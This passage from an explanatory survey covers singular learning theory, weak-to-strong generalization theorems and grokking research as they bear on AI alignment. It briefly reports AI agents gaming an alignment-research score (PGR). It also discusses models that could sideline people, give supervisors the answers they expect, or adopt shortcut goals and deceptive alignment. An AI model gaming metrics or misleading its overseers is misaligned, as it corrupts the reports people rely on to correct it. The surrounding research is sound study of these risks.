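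If a model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error of its Bayesian predictions on new data from the same source is about λ/n. Among equally accurate solutions, the posterior increasingly concentrates on those with the lowest λ. The error formula does not include the parameter count, so a huge network can generalize well under Bayesian learning.

### From the 2023 summit to Timaeus

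Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland did much to bring the theory into alignment research. A 2023 summit brought together people from singular learning theory and alignment. Timaeus, a new AI safety organization, was announced a few months later, in late October. It planned to work first on singular learning theory and on developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a network during training.

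In *Timaeus's First Four Months*, Hoogland (2024) listed whether singular learning theory was useful in deep learning as one of the group's main uncertainties. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that its papers had verified key predictions of the theory and that its researchers had scaled the methods to models with billions of parameters.

In June 2026, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026), researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched a larger nonprofit, Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its work extends well beyond singular learning theory. The founders write that the theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs.

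### Measuring the coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for fairly simple models. For larger ones, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ in the neighbourhood of the solution that training reached. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the standard method. It starts from the trained weights and takes many gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights near their starting point. If the loss is steep in many directions, the noise raises it a lot. The estimate is n times the average rise in loss, divided by log n, where n is the number of data points. For example, with a million data points and an average rise of 0.001, the estimate is 1,000/13.8, or about 72.

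In experiments on small transformers, changes in this estimate coincided with stages of learning. The models first learned which words tend to follow each other and later learned more complex skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence.

In a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, transformers had to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training, they first approached a general method with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to memorized solutions with a higher one. This is the same order as in the example above, with training steps in place of data points, but here the simpler solution was the one that generalized.

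Researchers have also applied these and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But an estimate for such a model is hard to interpret unless one already knows how the model works. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) instead studies simple computing machines whose internal structure is known exactly, and shows that in some cases the loss around a machine encodes that structure.

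Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a similar check on Pythia-1B, an open language model, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. Using interventions alone, they first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit responsible. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%.

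They then estimated each component's coefficient separately. In the fully trained model, switching off components with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The results over the course of training are less encouraging for tracking how a mechanism forms. Ji and colleagues followed a closely related quantity, the number of directions in which the loss rises steeply, through 154 saved versions of the model. The median correlation between changes in this number and changes in a component's importance was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it. The circuit's components grew more important along directions that were already steep, which does not raise the count. Monitoring λ alone could therefore miss a mechanism that is becoming stronger.

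### A simple approximation of human values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, uses the free energy formula to argue that even perfect training data may not produce an aligned model. It notes that most alignment techniques work by shaping the data a model learns from. Suppose the data specify human values so well that the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. That solution may still need to represent many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, which would give it a high λ. A shortcut that complies in most training cases could have a slightly higher loss but a much lower λ.

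The shortcut would then be solution A and the aligned model solution B, and the posterior would favour the shortcut until there was enough data. In CoinRun, nothing in the original training levels distinguished the two goals. This argument goes further, because the posterior can favour the shortcut even when the data distinguish it from the aligned model.

The amount of data needed to reach the crossover depends on how often the solutions differ. In the example, their average losses differ by 0.002. If they instead differed on only one training example in a million, by a loss of 2, the average difference would be 0.000002, and the crossover would rise from about 317,000 data points to about 500 million. If the formula describes training, a shortcut that fails only in rare situations could persist through a great deal of training data, even if those are the situations where failure could do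 the most harm.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about dangerous patterns in real data as well. For instance, a model might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them. Another example is that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps.

They call the theory's contribution a proof of concept, which is fair. They did not estimate λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of any model, so they are assuming that the aligned one is more complex. That assumption could be wrong, because a pointer to what people want might be fairly short, a point that also came up in the dispute over Hubinger's talk. The experiment they cite by Carroll and colleagues also shows that a preference for low λ can favour the better solution.

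They also discuss the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. Hoogland (2025) drew the same parallel in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The comparison supports having some theory of how models generalize, but it is not evidence for singular learning theory in particular.

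### Changing the data to change the model

The position paper proposed patterning, in which developers would work out how to change the training data to produce a chosen structure in the model. *Patterning* (2026) developed the idea on small models and synthetic tasks, partly by targeting the local learning coefficient.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) then tried it on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Such models often favour long, heavily formatted answers. They sampled parameters near the trained solution to estimate how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training examples would affect this bias, then reweighted the examples and retrained the model.

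On test cases where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed. But the intervention also cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on one set of safety questions that a model should answer, where style favours the right response. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training examples in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A more detailed target produced a smaller gain where style favours the wrong answer, 10.2 percentage points, but improved overall accuracy by 1.7 points.

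This is the programme's most practical result so far, although the researchers used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success. The result depends on the theory's description of a trained network as a local posterior, but it doesn't test whether training tends to find solutions with a low λ.

### Terms the formula leaves out

The theory came under detailed criticism in April 2026, in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A reader asked whether the theory had already explained why large networks trained with SGD generalize. Murfet answered that it had not. He said it shows that very large models need not generalize poorly under Bayesian learning, and that knowing this would have spared theorists years of confusion. But showing that good generalization is possible does not explain why it happens. Lucius added that the theory shows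 only that networks strongly favour some solutions over others, not that the favoured ones are good.

One critic went further and questioned the free energy formula itself. Its two terms are certain to dominate only when n is large enough, but the puzzle about generalization concerns models with more parameters than data. The critic guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly before the omitted terms become unimportant.

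The omitted terms can change the result. By the formula, A's free energy is about 376 lower than B's at 100,000 data points. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the squared length of B's weight vector is 0.32 smaller than A's, the prior lowers B's free energy relative to A's by 0.32/(2 × 0.02²) = 400, so B's free energy is then lower than A's.

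Murfet objected to calling the theory one about infinite data. He said the surprising part of Watanabe's work is that the geometry of the average loss governs how models behave on finite datasets. He added that physicists and applied mathematicians constantly use expansions of this kind, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. The critic replied that one can also estimate the omitted terms by reasoning or work out special cases, and invited Murfet to make the opposite guess. The critic admitted that they had not done a rigorous analysis.

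Murfet's defence justifies trying the formula on real networks, but it does not address the guess about the size of the omitted terms. The critic also described a form of Bayesian learning that keeps every setting whose outputs fall within a fixed margin of the training labels. The loss is then flat around almost every solution, so λ is zero for nearly all of them and cannot explain why some are more probable than others.

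### What the estimator measures

The critic also suspected that estimates of λ might not be close to its true value. Seven months later, Ji and colleagues found some support for this. In Pythia-1B, the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the prior. They had to restrict the samples to a region where predictions stayed the same.

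Their finding weakens any argument that puts such estimates into the free energy formula. The earlier estimates can still be meaningful, since a quantity can track stages of learning without being the true λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) makes the related point that it can be hard to tell whether a sampler has converged when the true coefficient is unknown. Researchers can check their samplers on models with known coefficients, such as deep linear networks, and *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing them.

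Mathematical work on the coefficient also continues. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound and cites the estimator of Lau and colleagues as one reason for interest in the subject. Alignment research has therefore begun to influence learning theory in turn, as a measure that alignment researchers adopted helps motivate new theorems.

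### From the posterior to gradient descent

The most important objection to the safety argument is that developers do not train networks by Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the solutions with the highest posterior probability. Murfet expects the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning to be smaller than it seems. He thinks the relative probabilities of regions under the posterior largely determine where SGD goes, but said that the work to show this remains to be done.

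*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) modelled the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It concluded that SGD's long-run distribution is the posterior, modified to account for which regions SGD can reach. The derivation assumes large training batches and a λ that stays roughly constant within each region.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. In one case it covers, the loss is x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. The x-axis has λ = ½ and the y-axis has λ = ¼. If the weights start on the x-axis, the valley around them gets wider towards the origin, and the noise tends to carry them that way. When the learning rate is very small, they should eventually reach the y-axis and stay on it. The weights thus move to solutions with the same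 loss but a lower λ.

Larsson derived a candidate for this motion for a broad class of losses, but did not prove that the process converges to it. His analysis also excludes networks with some common activation functions, and the noise in real SGD is not equal in all directions. The result makes Murfet's expectation more plausible but does not establish it for the networks that developers train.

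Even if researchers fully established how SGD relates to the posterior, a gap would remain for alignment. Levine points out that nothing in the theory implies that the solution with the lowest λ behaves as intended rather than taking a shortcut that fails in new situations. To make the CoinRun problem precise, Levine considers a small network that learns to imitate good play on a line, with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the training episodes, and asks how likely the network is to move right when the coin is elsewhere. For linear models, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the input is encoded and not on the initial weights. For ordinary networks the question is open, even with only two neurons in the hidden layer.

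## Theorems about weak supervisors and stronger models

Work on weak-to-strong generalization began with an alignment question, unlike the cases so far, in which alignment researchers looked for uses for existing theory. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI asked how well a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's flawed labels. Learning theorists then set out to prove when the strong model will do better than its supervisor.

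### A small model in place of a human

Developers train today's models partly on human judgements of their outputs. If models become much more capable than people, the human judges will often be wrong about things the models could get right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human judges.

They fine-tuned a small language model (the teacher) on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

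PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0. Because PGR is a ratio, a rise from 90% to 91% under a ceiling of 92% also gives 0.5.

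Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. It was usually about 0.1 for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of the three tasks to real alignment training. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between teacher and student was widest.

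Burns and colleagues suggested that the student has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. They left open what makes a concept easy to bring out and how much the type of error in the labels matters. Theorists could study both questions with tools they already had.

### Benign overfitting

A large student can fit all of its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts well on new inputs. This can happen well past the interpolation threshold.

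For example, suppose a linear model has one useful feature, which is +1 or −1 and always equals the correct label. It also has a million junk features, which are random numbers with a typical size of 0.01. Of the 100 training examples, 30 have the wrong label. The junk part of each example has a length of about 10, and because there are so many junk features, the junk parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore use an example's junk part to adjust its output on that example with almost no effect on the others.

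The perfect fit with the smallest norm gives the useful feature a weight of (70 − 30)/(100 + 10²) = 0.2. The private directions supply the rest of each label, so the model reproduces all 100 labels, including the 30 wrong ones. On a new input, the useful feature contributes 0.2 in the correct direction, while the junk part typically contributes only about 0.01 because it is nearly perpendicular to all the private directions. The model therefore classifies almost every new input correctly.

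The overfitting is benign only because the junk is spread across so many features. With 1,000 junk features of the same total length, they would contribute roughly 0.3, enough to reverse many predictions.

### A teacher close to guessing

The wrong labels in this example are random, but a teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student might learn. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proved that a student can succeed even if it can represent that pattern exactly.

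The teacher and student are both linear classifiers. Each has features that represent what it learned in pretraining. A few favoured features have a large variance, and a great many others have a small variance. The correct label is the sign of one favoured feature. The teacher's features are a subset of the student's, rescaled so that the favoured ones stand out less. The student can therefore represent any rule the teacher can learn.

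The teacher takes the minimum-norm fit to n correctly labeled examples. The useful feature is barely more prominent than the teacher's other features, so the teacher's rule depends mostly on irrelevant ones and its accuracy is close to 50%. The teacher then labels m further examples, where m is much larger than n, and the student takes the minimum-norm fit to those labels.

A feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to affect the output, so the minimum-norm solution relies mainly on such features. The useful feature is much more prominent for the student than for the teacher. Over many examples, the teacher's slight tendency towards the correct label adds up along this feature, while the student fits much of the remaining pattern with small features that matter little on new inputs. Wu and Sahai split the student's score on a new input into a part that follows the useful feature,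 with size S, and an independent remainder, with size C. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan(S/C)

This gives 53% when S/C is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10.

Whether the ratio grows or shrinks depends on m, the number of weak labels. Suppose the teacher has n² features and the student n⁴, with √n favoured features each. Suppose also that favoured features have about n^0.3 times the variance of the others for the teacher, and about n^2.4 times for the student. The theorem then implies that, as n grows, the student ends up guessing if m is between n and n^1.2 but approaches perfect accuracy if m is between n^1.2 and n^1.6. For n = 1,000, n^1.2 and n^1.6 are around 4,000 and 63,000, though the theorem fixes only the exponents of these boundaries. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually with m.

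The student's advantage comes entirely from its better features. If the teacher and student have the same features, the student gains nothing under the theorem, so a model cannot improve itself this way.

With support from an OpenAI grant for alignment research, Wu and Sahai built on earlier proofs of benign overfitting in classification. Those proofs assumed that the labels depended on a single favoured feature, or one per class. A teacher's labels depend on many features at once, so Wu and Sahai had to extend the method.

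### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already found a simpler guarantee for tasks where the model predicts a number. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its teacher's, and proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is 3x₁, but the teacher has learned 2x₁ + x₂, so its average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The student's representation contains x₁ but not x₂. Its closest match to the teacher is 2x₁, which has a misfit of 1 and an error of 1. The student's error is lower because it cannot express the teacher's x₂ term, which was wrong. The proof applies a version of Pythagoras's theorem to the triangle whose corners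 are the teacher, the student and the truth.

If the student could also use x₂, it would copy 2x₁ + x₂ exactly, so the misfit would be zero and the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The guarantee therefore depends on the student being unable to copy its teacher, whereas Wu and Sahai's student could copy its teacher but doesn't.

The exact bound also assumes that the student can represent the correct answer, that training finds the best possible fit to the teacher, and that the student's functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training only a network's last linear layer satisfies the convexity condition. A second theorem relaxes the first two assumptions but adds error terms to the bound.

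Those terms can be large. In an experiment on predicting a chemical property of molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained the same student under eight teachers and picked the teacher with the smallest value of error minus misfit. Its student had the lowest true error of the eight, but that error was 1.07, well above the 0.90 that the exact bound would allow. Using this rule also requires correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

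In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the bound to classification. They also weakened the convexity condition by letting the student be a mixture of k models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows.

### Early stopping in random-feature networks

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can surpass its teacher without any pretraining. Burns and colleagues had explained their own results by what the student learned in pretraining. In the 2025 paper, the teacher and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer stays random, and the student has more neurons. In this setting, the gain comes from stopping the student's training early.

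As in kernel regression, the student learns different patterns at different speeds. Suppose the correct answer consists of one pattern with strength 1, which the student learns at rate 1. The teacher has learned this pattern with strength 0.9 and added a spurious pattern with strength 0.3, which the student learns at rate 0.01. The teacher's squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−rate × t) of each of the teacher's patterns.

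| Training time | Correct pattern | Spurious pattern | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

At time 5, the student has about a ninth of its teacher's error. With unlimited training, it becomes a copy of the teacher.

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. If the correct answer has an average square of 1, the student's error is at least roughly the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.99 can hardly help. This limit is consistent with Wu and Sahai's result about teachers that are close to guessing, because their result counts wrong classifications instead of measuring squared error. A student that always predicts a tenth of the right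 value has a squared error of 0.81 but classifies every example correctly, because its predictions always have the right sign.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated the error of an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. They rely on an approximation that they support with simulations but have not proved for these networks. When the correct answer is a single pattern that the teacher has enough neurons to learn, stopping at the best time reduces the student's error to the square of the teacher's. With several patterns, the student may begin to copy the teacher's errors on one before it has learned another. In one such case, the teacher's error shrinks like d⁻³ as the input dimension d grows, while the best student's error shrinks like d⁻⁵. This is a large improvement, but less than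 the d⁻⁶ that squaring would give.

If part of the correct answer is beyond the teacher's capacity, it is missing from the labels, and a student that starts from random features has no other source of information about it. The student can then improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. This limit matters for superhuman systems because people would most want help with the parts of a task they cannot judge themselves.

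### Features from pretraining

A pretrained model does have another source, and newer theory tries to include it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) models a student that already has features for many tasks. Under the paper's conditions, weak labels for one task bring out the right feature and leave the others intact. The student surpasses the teacher in that it keeps its knowledge of the other tasks, which the teacher never had. On the task itself, the teacher's error still limits how closely the student can match the right feature. This claim is narrower than the one Burns and colleagues made about accuracy.

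The analysis does offer a reason for one of their findings, that results on the chatbot preference task improved when they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without labels. In the model, this step concentrates the student on inputs relevant to the task, and poor concentration is one of the factors that limit its accuracy.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) also goes beyond fixed features by studying convolutional networks. Like the work on random features, it finds that early stopping helps when data is plentiful.

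### Errors that are easy to copy

Each of these results holds only if the teacher's errors are harder for the student to learn than the correct answer. In the table, the student learned the spurious pattern 100 times more slowly. If the student learned it at rate 1 instead, the error at time 5 would be 0.100, the same as the teacher's, and no stopping time would give a much lower error.

Human errors may well be of this easily learned kind. For example, raters who consistently prefer longer answers produce a simple pattern that a model can learn quickly. Burns and colleagues tested several kinds of error by flipping enough correct labels to match a weak model's accuracy. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flipped labels were random, but when the wrong labels were those of the longest prompts, the students learned the errors much faster than they learned those of a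 real weak model.

In an extreme test, the researchers included the teacher's answer in every prompt, so copying it took no skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, PGR was about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 in this test.

Another of their experiments closely resembles Wu and Sahai's setting. The teacher was a linear classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could represent the teacher perfectly, but it barely improved on the teacher. Wu and Sahai's theorem requires the correct answer to lie along a favoured feature and the student to have far more features than labels, and real features may not meet either condition. Wu and Sahai expect students trained by gradient descent to imitate their teachers once weak labels greatly outnumber features.

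Larger students in the main experiments copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models. Their students had not learned to predict the small language models that taught them, whereas a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. It could learn to give the answer its supervisor expects instead of the one best supported by what it has learned.

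Early stopping has a practical problem too, because finding the best time to stop requires correct labels, and supervisors of a superhuman model would have only weak ones. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment according to the correct labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points, while stopping according to the weak labels achieved only about a third of that gain.

Researchers have begun to study systematic errors directly, judging by the title of *Does weak-to-strong generalization happen under spurious correlations?*, which *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites. But none of the theorems above models a student with goals of its own, so they do not address deceptive alignment.

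### Use by alignment researchers

Alignment teams have adopted the experimental setup and its measure, PGR. In 2026, Anthropic used PGR as the target for AI agents doing alignment research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was one with 0.5 billion. After five more days, copies of Claude reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

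A high PGR did not guarantee a useful method. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Agents that search by trial and error can use a score without a theorem that predicts it. But PGR requires correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement. A theorem could in principle replace the score on those tasks, but only if someone could check its assumptions without such labels.

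The theorems themselves have had less visible use. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several of them and addresses how to choose a weak supervisor in practice. The clearest use in an alignment argument is in a LessWrong post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025). Its author starts from a theoretical condition for such generalization, that the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. The author concludes that the effect must disappear when the student is strong enough and has enough weak labels, because it will then learn the mistakes too.

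The author proposes a remedy that treats each weak label as limited evidence and caps the total. Suppose the first label doubles the odds of a hypothesis, the second multiplies them by √2, the third by the square root of that, and so on. Even an unlimited number of labels then multiplies the odds by at most 4, so the teacher can never completely override what the student already knows. The author calls the details rushed and admits to not having absorbed the theory's technical arguments. The author also contacted one of the researchers behind the original OpenAI paper, who had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

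## Grokking experiments

The theorems about weak supervisors depend on how fast a model learns right and wrong patterns. These speeds are hard to measure in a language model because nobody has a full list of the patterns it has learned, but researchers can measure them in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. These networks sometimes show grokking, which means they generalize only long after they fit their training data. Alignment researchers soon began studying grokking, and learning theorists have since built on their work.

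### Division modulo 97

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b modulo 97. For example, 3/5 = 20 because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no digits to work with.

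The network trained on half the table and got almost all of those entries right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, near the smallest workable training sets, a 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. The network failed to generalize on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

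### An algorithm made of waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) started from the safety concern that larger models can abruptly acquire behaviours such as exploiting flaws in their reward. They wanted a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before the visible jump. They took the concept from Boaz Barak and other theorists, who had proved that training would gradually amplify a particular mechanism. This is a case of use because the concept shaped what they looked for.

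They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. From its weights, they worked out that it turns each number into angles on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

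With equal weights, the sum is 5 when c is right, because every cosine equals 1, and about −2 when c is off by one. A single wave with k = 1 would give 1 and 0.998 for these two answers, which are hard to tell apart, so several faster waves help.

When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose significantly. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. They based two progress measures on these interventions. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept, and excluded loss is computed on the training data with those five removed.

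| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High | The network memorizes |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high | The wave algorithm forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | The memorized solution fades |

Most of the algorithm was therefore in place before the network's performance on new pairs improved. But Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network used. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when performance would jump.

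The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that one measure of the waves tracks grokking well for modular addition and a different one for multiplication. Yet Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same problem as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Lin's empirical NTK is a more general tool, and it also picked out waves in a network of this kind.

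### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives the switch from memorizing to generalizing. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a theory that made new predictions.

A circuit here is an internal mechanism that computes the network's answers. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data perfectly. Training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in the right answers, which takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but the network learns it more slowly, the result is grokking.

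Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer on a new example, but a memorizing circuit has to store it. In a made-up example, suppose the generalizing circuit has a weight penalty of 900 units however many examples there are, and the memorizing circuit has a penalty of 0.5 units per example. With 1,000 examples, the memorizing circuit is more efficient because its penalty is only 500, but with 3,000 examples its penalty rises to 1,500 and the generalizing circuit is more efficient. The penalties are equal at 1,800 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

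To measure the parameter norm needed for memorizing alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done in 2016. The norm needed rose with the size of the dataset, while the norm needed by the generalizing circuit stayed the same. They then took networks that could add modulo 113 perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the addition table. The theory predicted "ungrokking", a return to memorization once the remaining data fell below the critical size. Test accuracy did collapse to near zero, although the networks saw no new examples. As predicted, the dataset size at which it collapsed did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

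The theory allowed, but did not require, a mixture of the two circuits near the critical dataset size. Out of 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%.

Advance predictions like these are much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to known results. But the theory relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the implicit regularization of gradient descent may have a similar effect, which would also explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay.

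The theory partly answers Zhang and colleagues' question of why networks that can memorize anything still generalize. It is less informative about misaligned goals. Memorizing becomes inefficient because the circuit has to change with each new example, but an agent that always runs right would not have to change if it were trained on more of the original CoinRun levels.

### One process or two

Lauro Langosco, who had led the CoinRun experiments, co-wrote *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023), which argued that grokking is the same process as double descent over training time. In the paper's model, a network learns three kinds of pattern: a rule of thumb that is learned quickly and generalizes, a pattern that is learned slightly more slowly and overfits, and a pattern that is learned slowly, generalizes well, and is the one the network eventually relies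 on. If the rule of thumb covers many examples, test accuracy rises, dips and rises again, as in double descent. If it covers almost none, test accuracy stays near chance until the slowly learned pattern takes over, as in grokking.

In the division task, the network learned a rule of thumb early in training, that 0 divided by anything is 0, which gave a small, brief rise in test accuracy. As it memorized the training entries, its accuracy on the other test entries fell below chance.

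The model has enough adjustable parameters to produce many different curves, so fitting two known ones is weak evidence for it. The researchers also predicted that grokking would appear as networks grow, which was a better test. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks could fit the training set, and fell again. Test accuracy caught up with training accuracy only at larger widths.

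Davies and colleagues give safety as a reason for the work, since developers may need to be certain a model is safe before scaling it beyond their control. They also warn that a better science of deep learning could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

Two Harvard undergraduates have since extended the result in a project inspired by a course on the theory of neural computation. Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that small networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the training set often generalized without any delay. Capacity alone therefore does not explain when grokking starts. They measured how long networks of each size took to learn modular division and to memorize an equivalent set of random labels. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorization sped up more, so above a certain size it came first.

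Across ten primes, this crossing point put the sizes at which grokking began in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but it typically overestimated the sizes themselves by about 48%. The fitted curves also implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

### A test case for theorists

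The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered has become a standard problem in learning theory. Simon and colleagues include modular arithmetic in their list of nonlinear settings that theorists can analyse mathematically. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work proved that the wave solution maximizes the margin, which is roughly how far the right answer's score exceeds those of the wrong ones. Simon and colleagues also cite theorems showing that training drives certain networks towards maximum-margin solutions. Together, these results suggest why training would produce the wave solution rather than another perfect fit, much as the minimum-norm result explains the choice of (1, 2) in the two-weight example.

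These explanations don't yet cover every network that learns the task. The same 2025 paper notes that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the problem to sums of more than two numbers and recommends it for testing theories of approximation, optimization and generalization. It also says that a full theoretical account of how transformers do addition remains difficult.

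Physicists have approached grokking as a phase transition, like the condensation of vapour into water. Nanda and colleagues had suggested the connection, and Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, cite them for it. In their model, a quantity Φ measures how closely a neuron's weights match a useful feature of the task, and a value of Φ has probability proportional to

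e^(−d·S(Φ))

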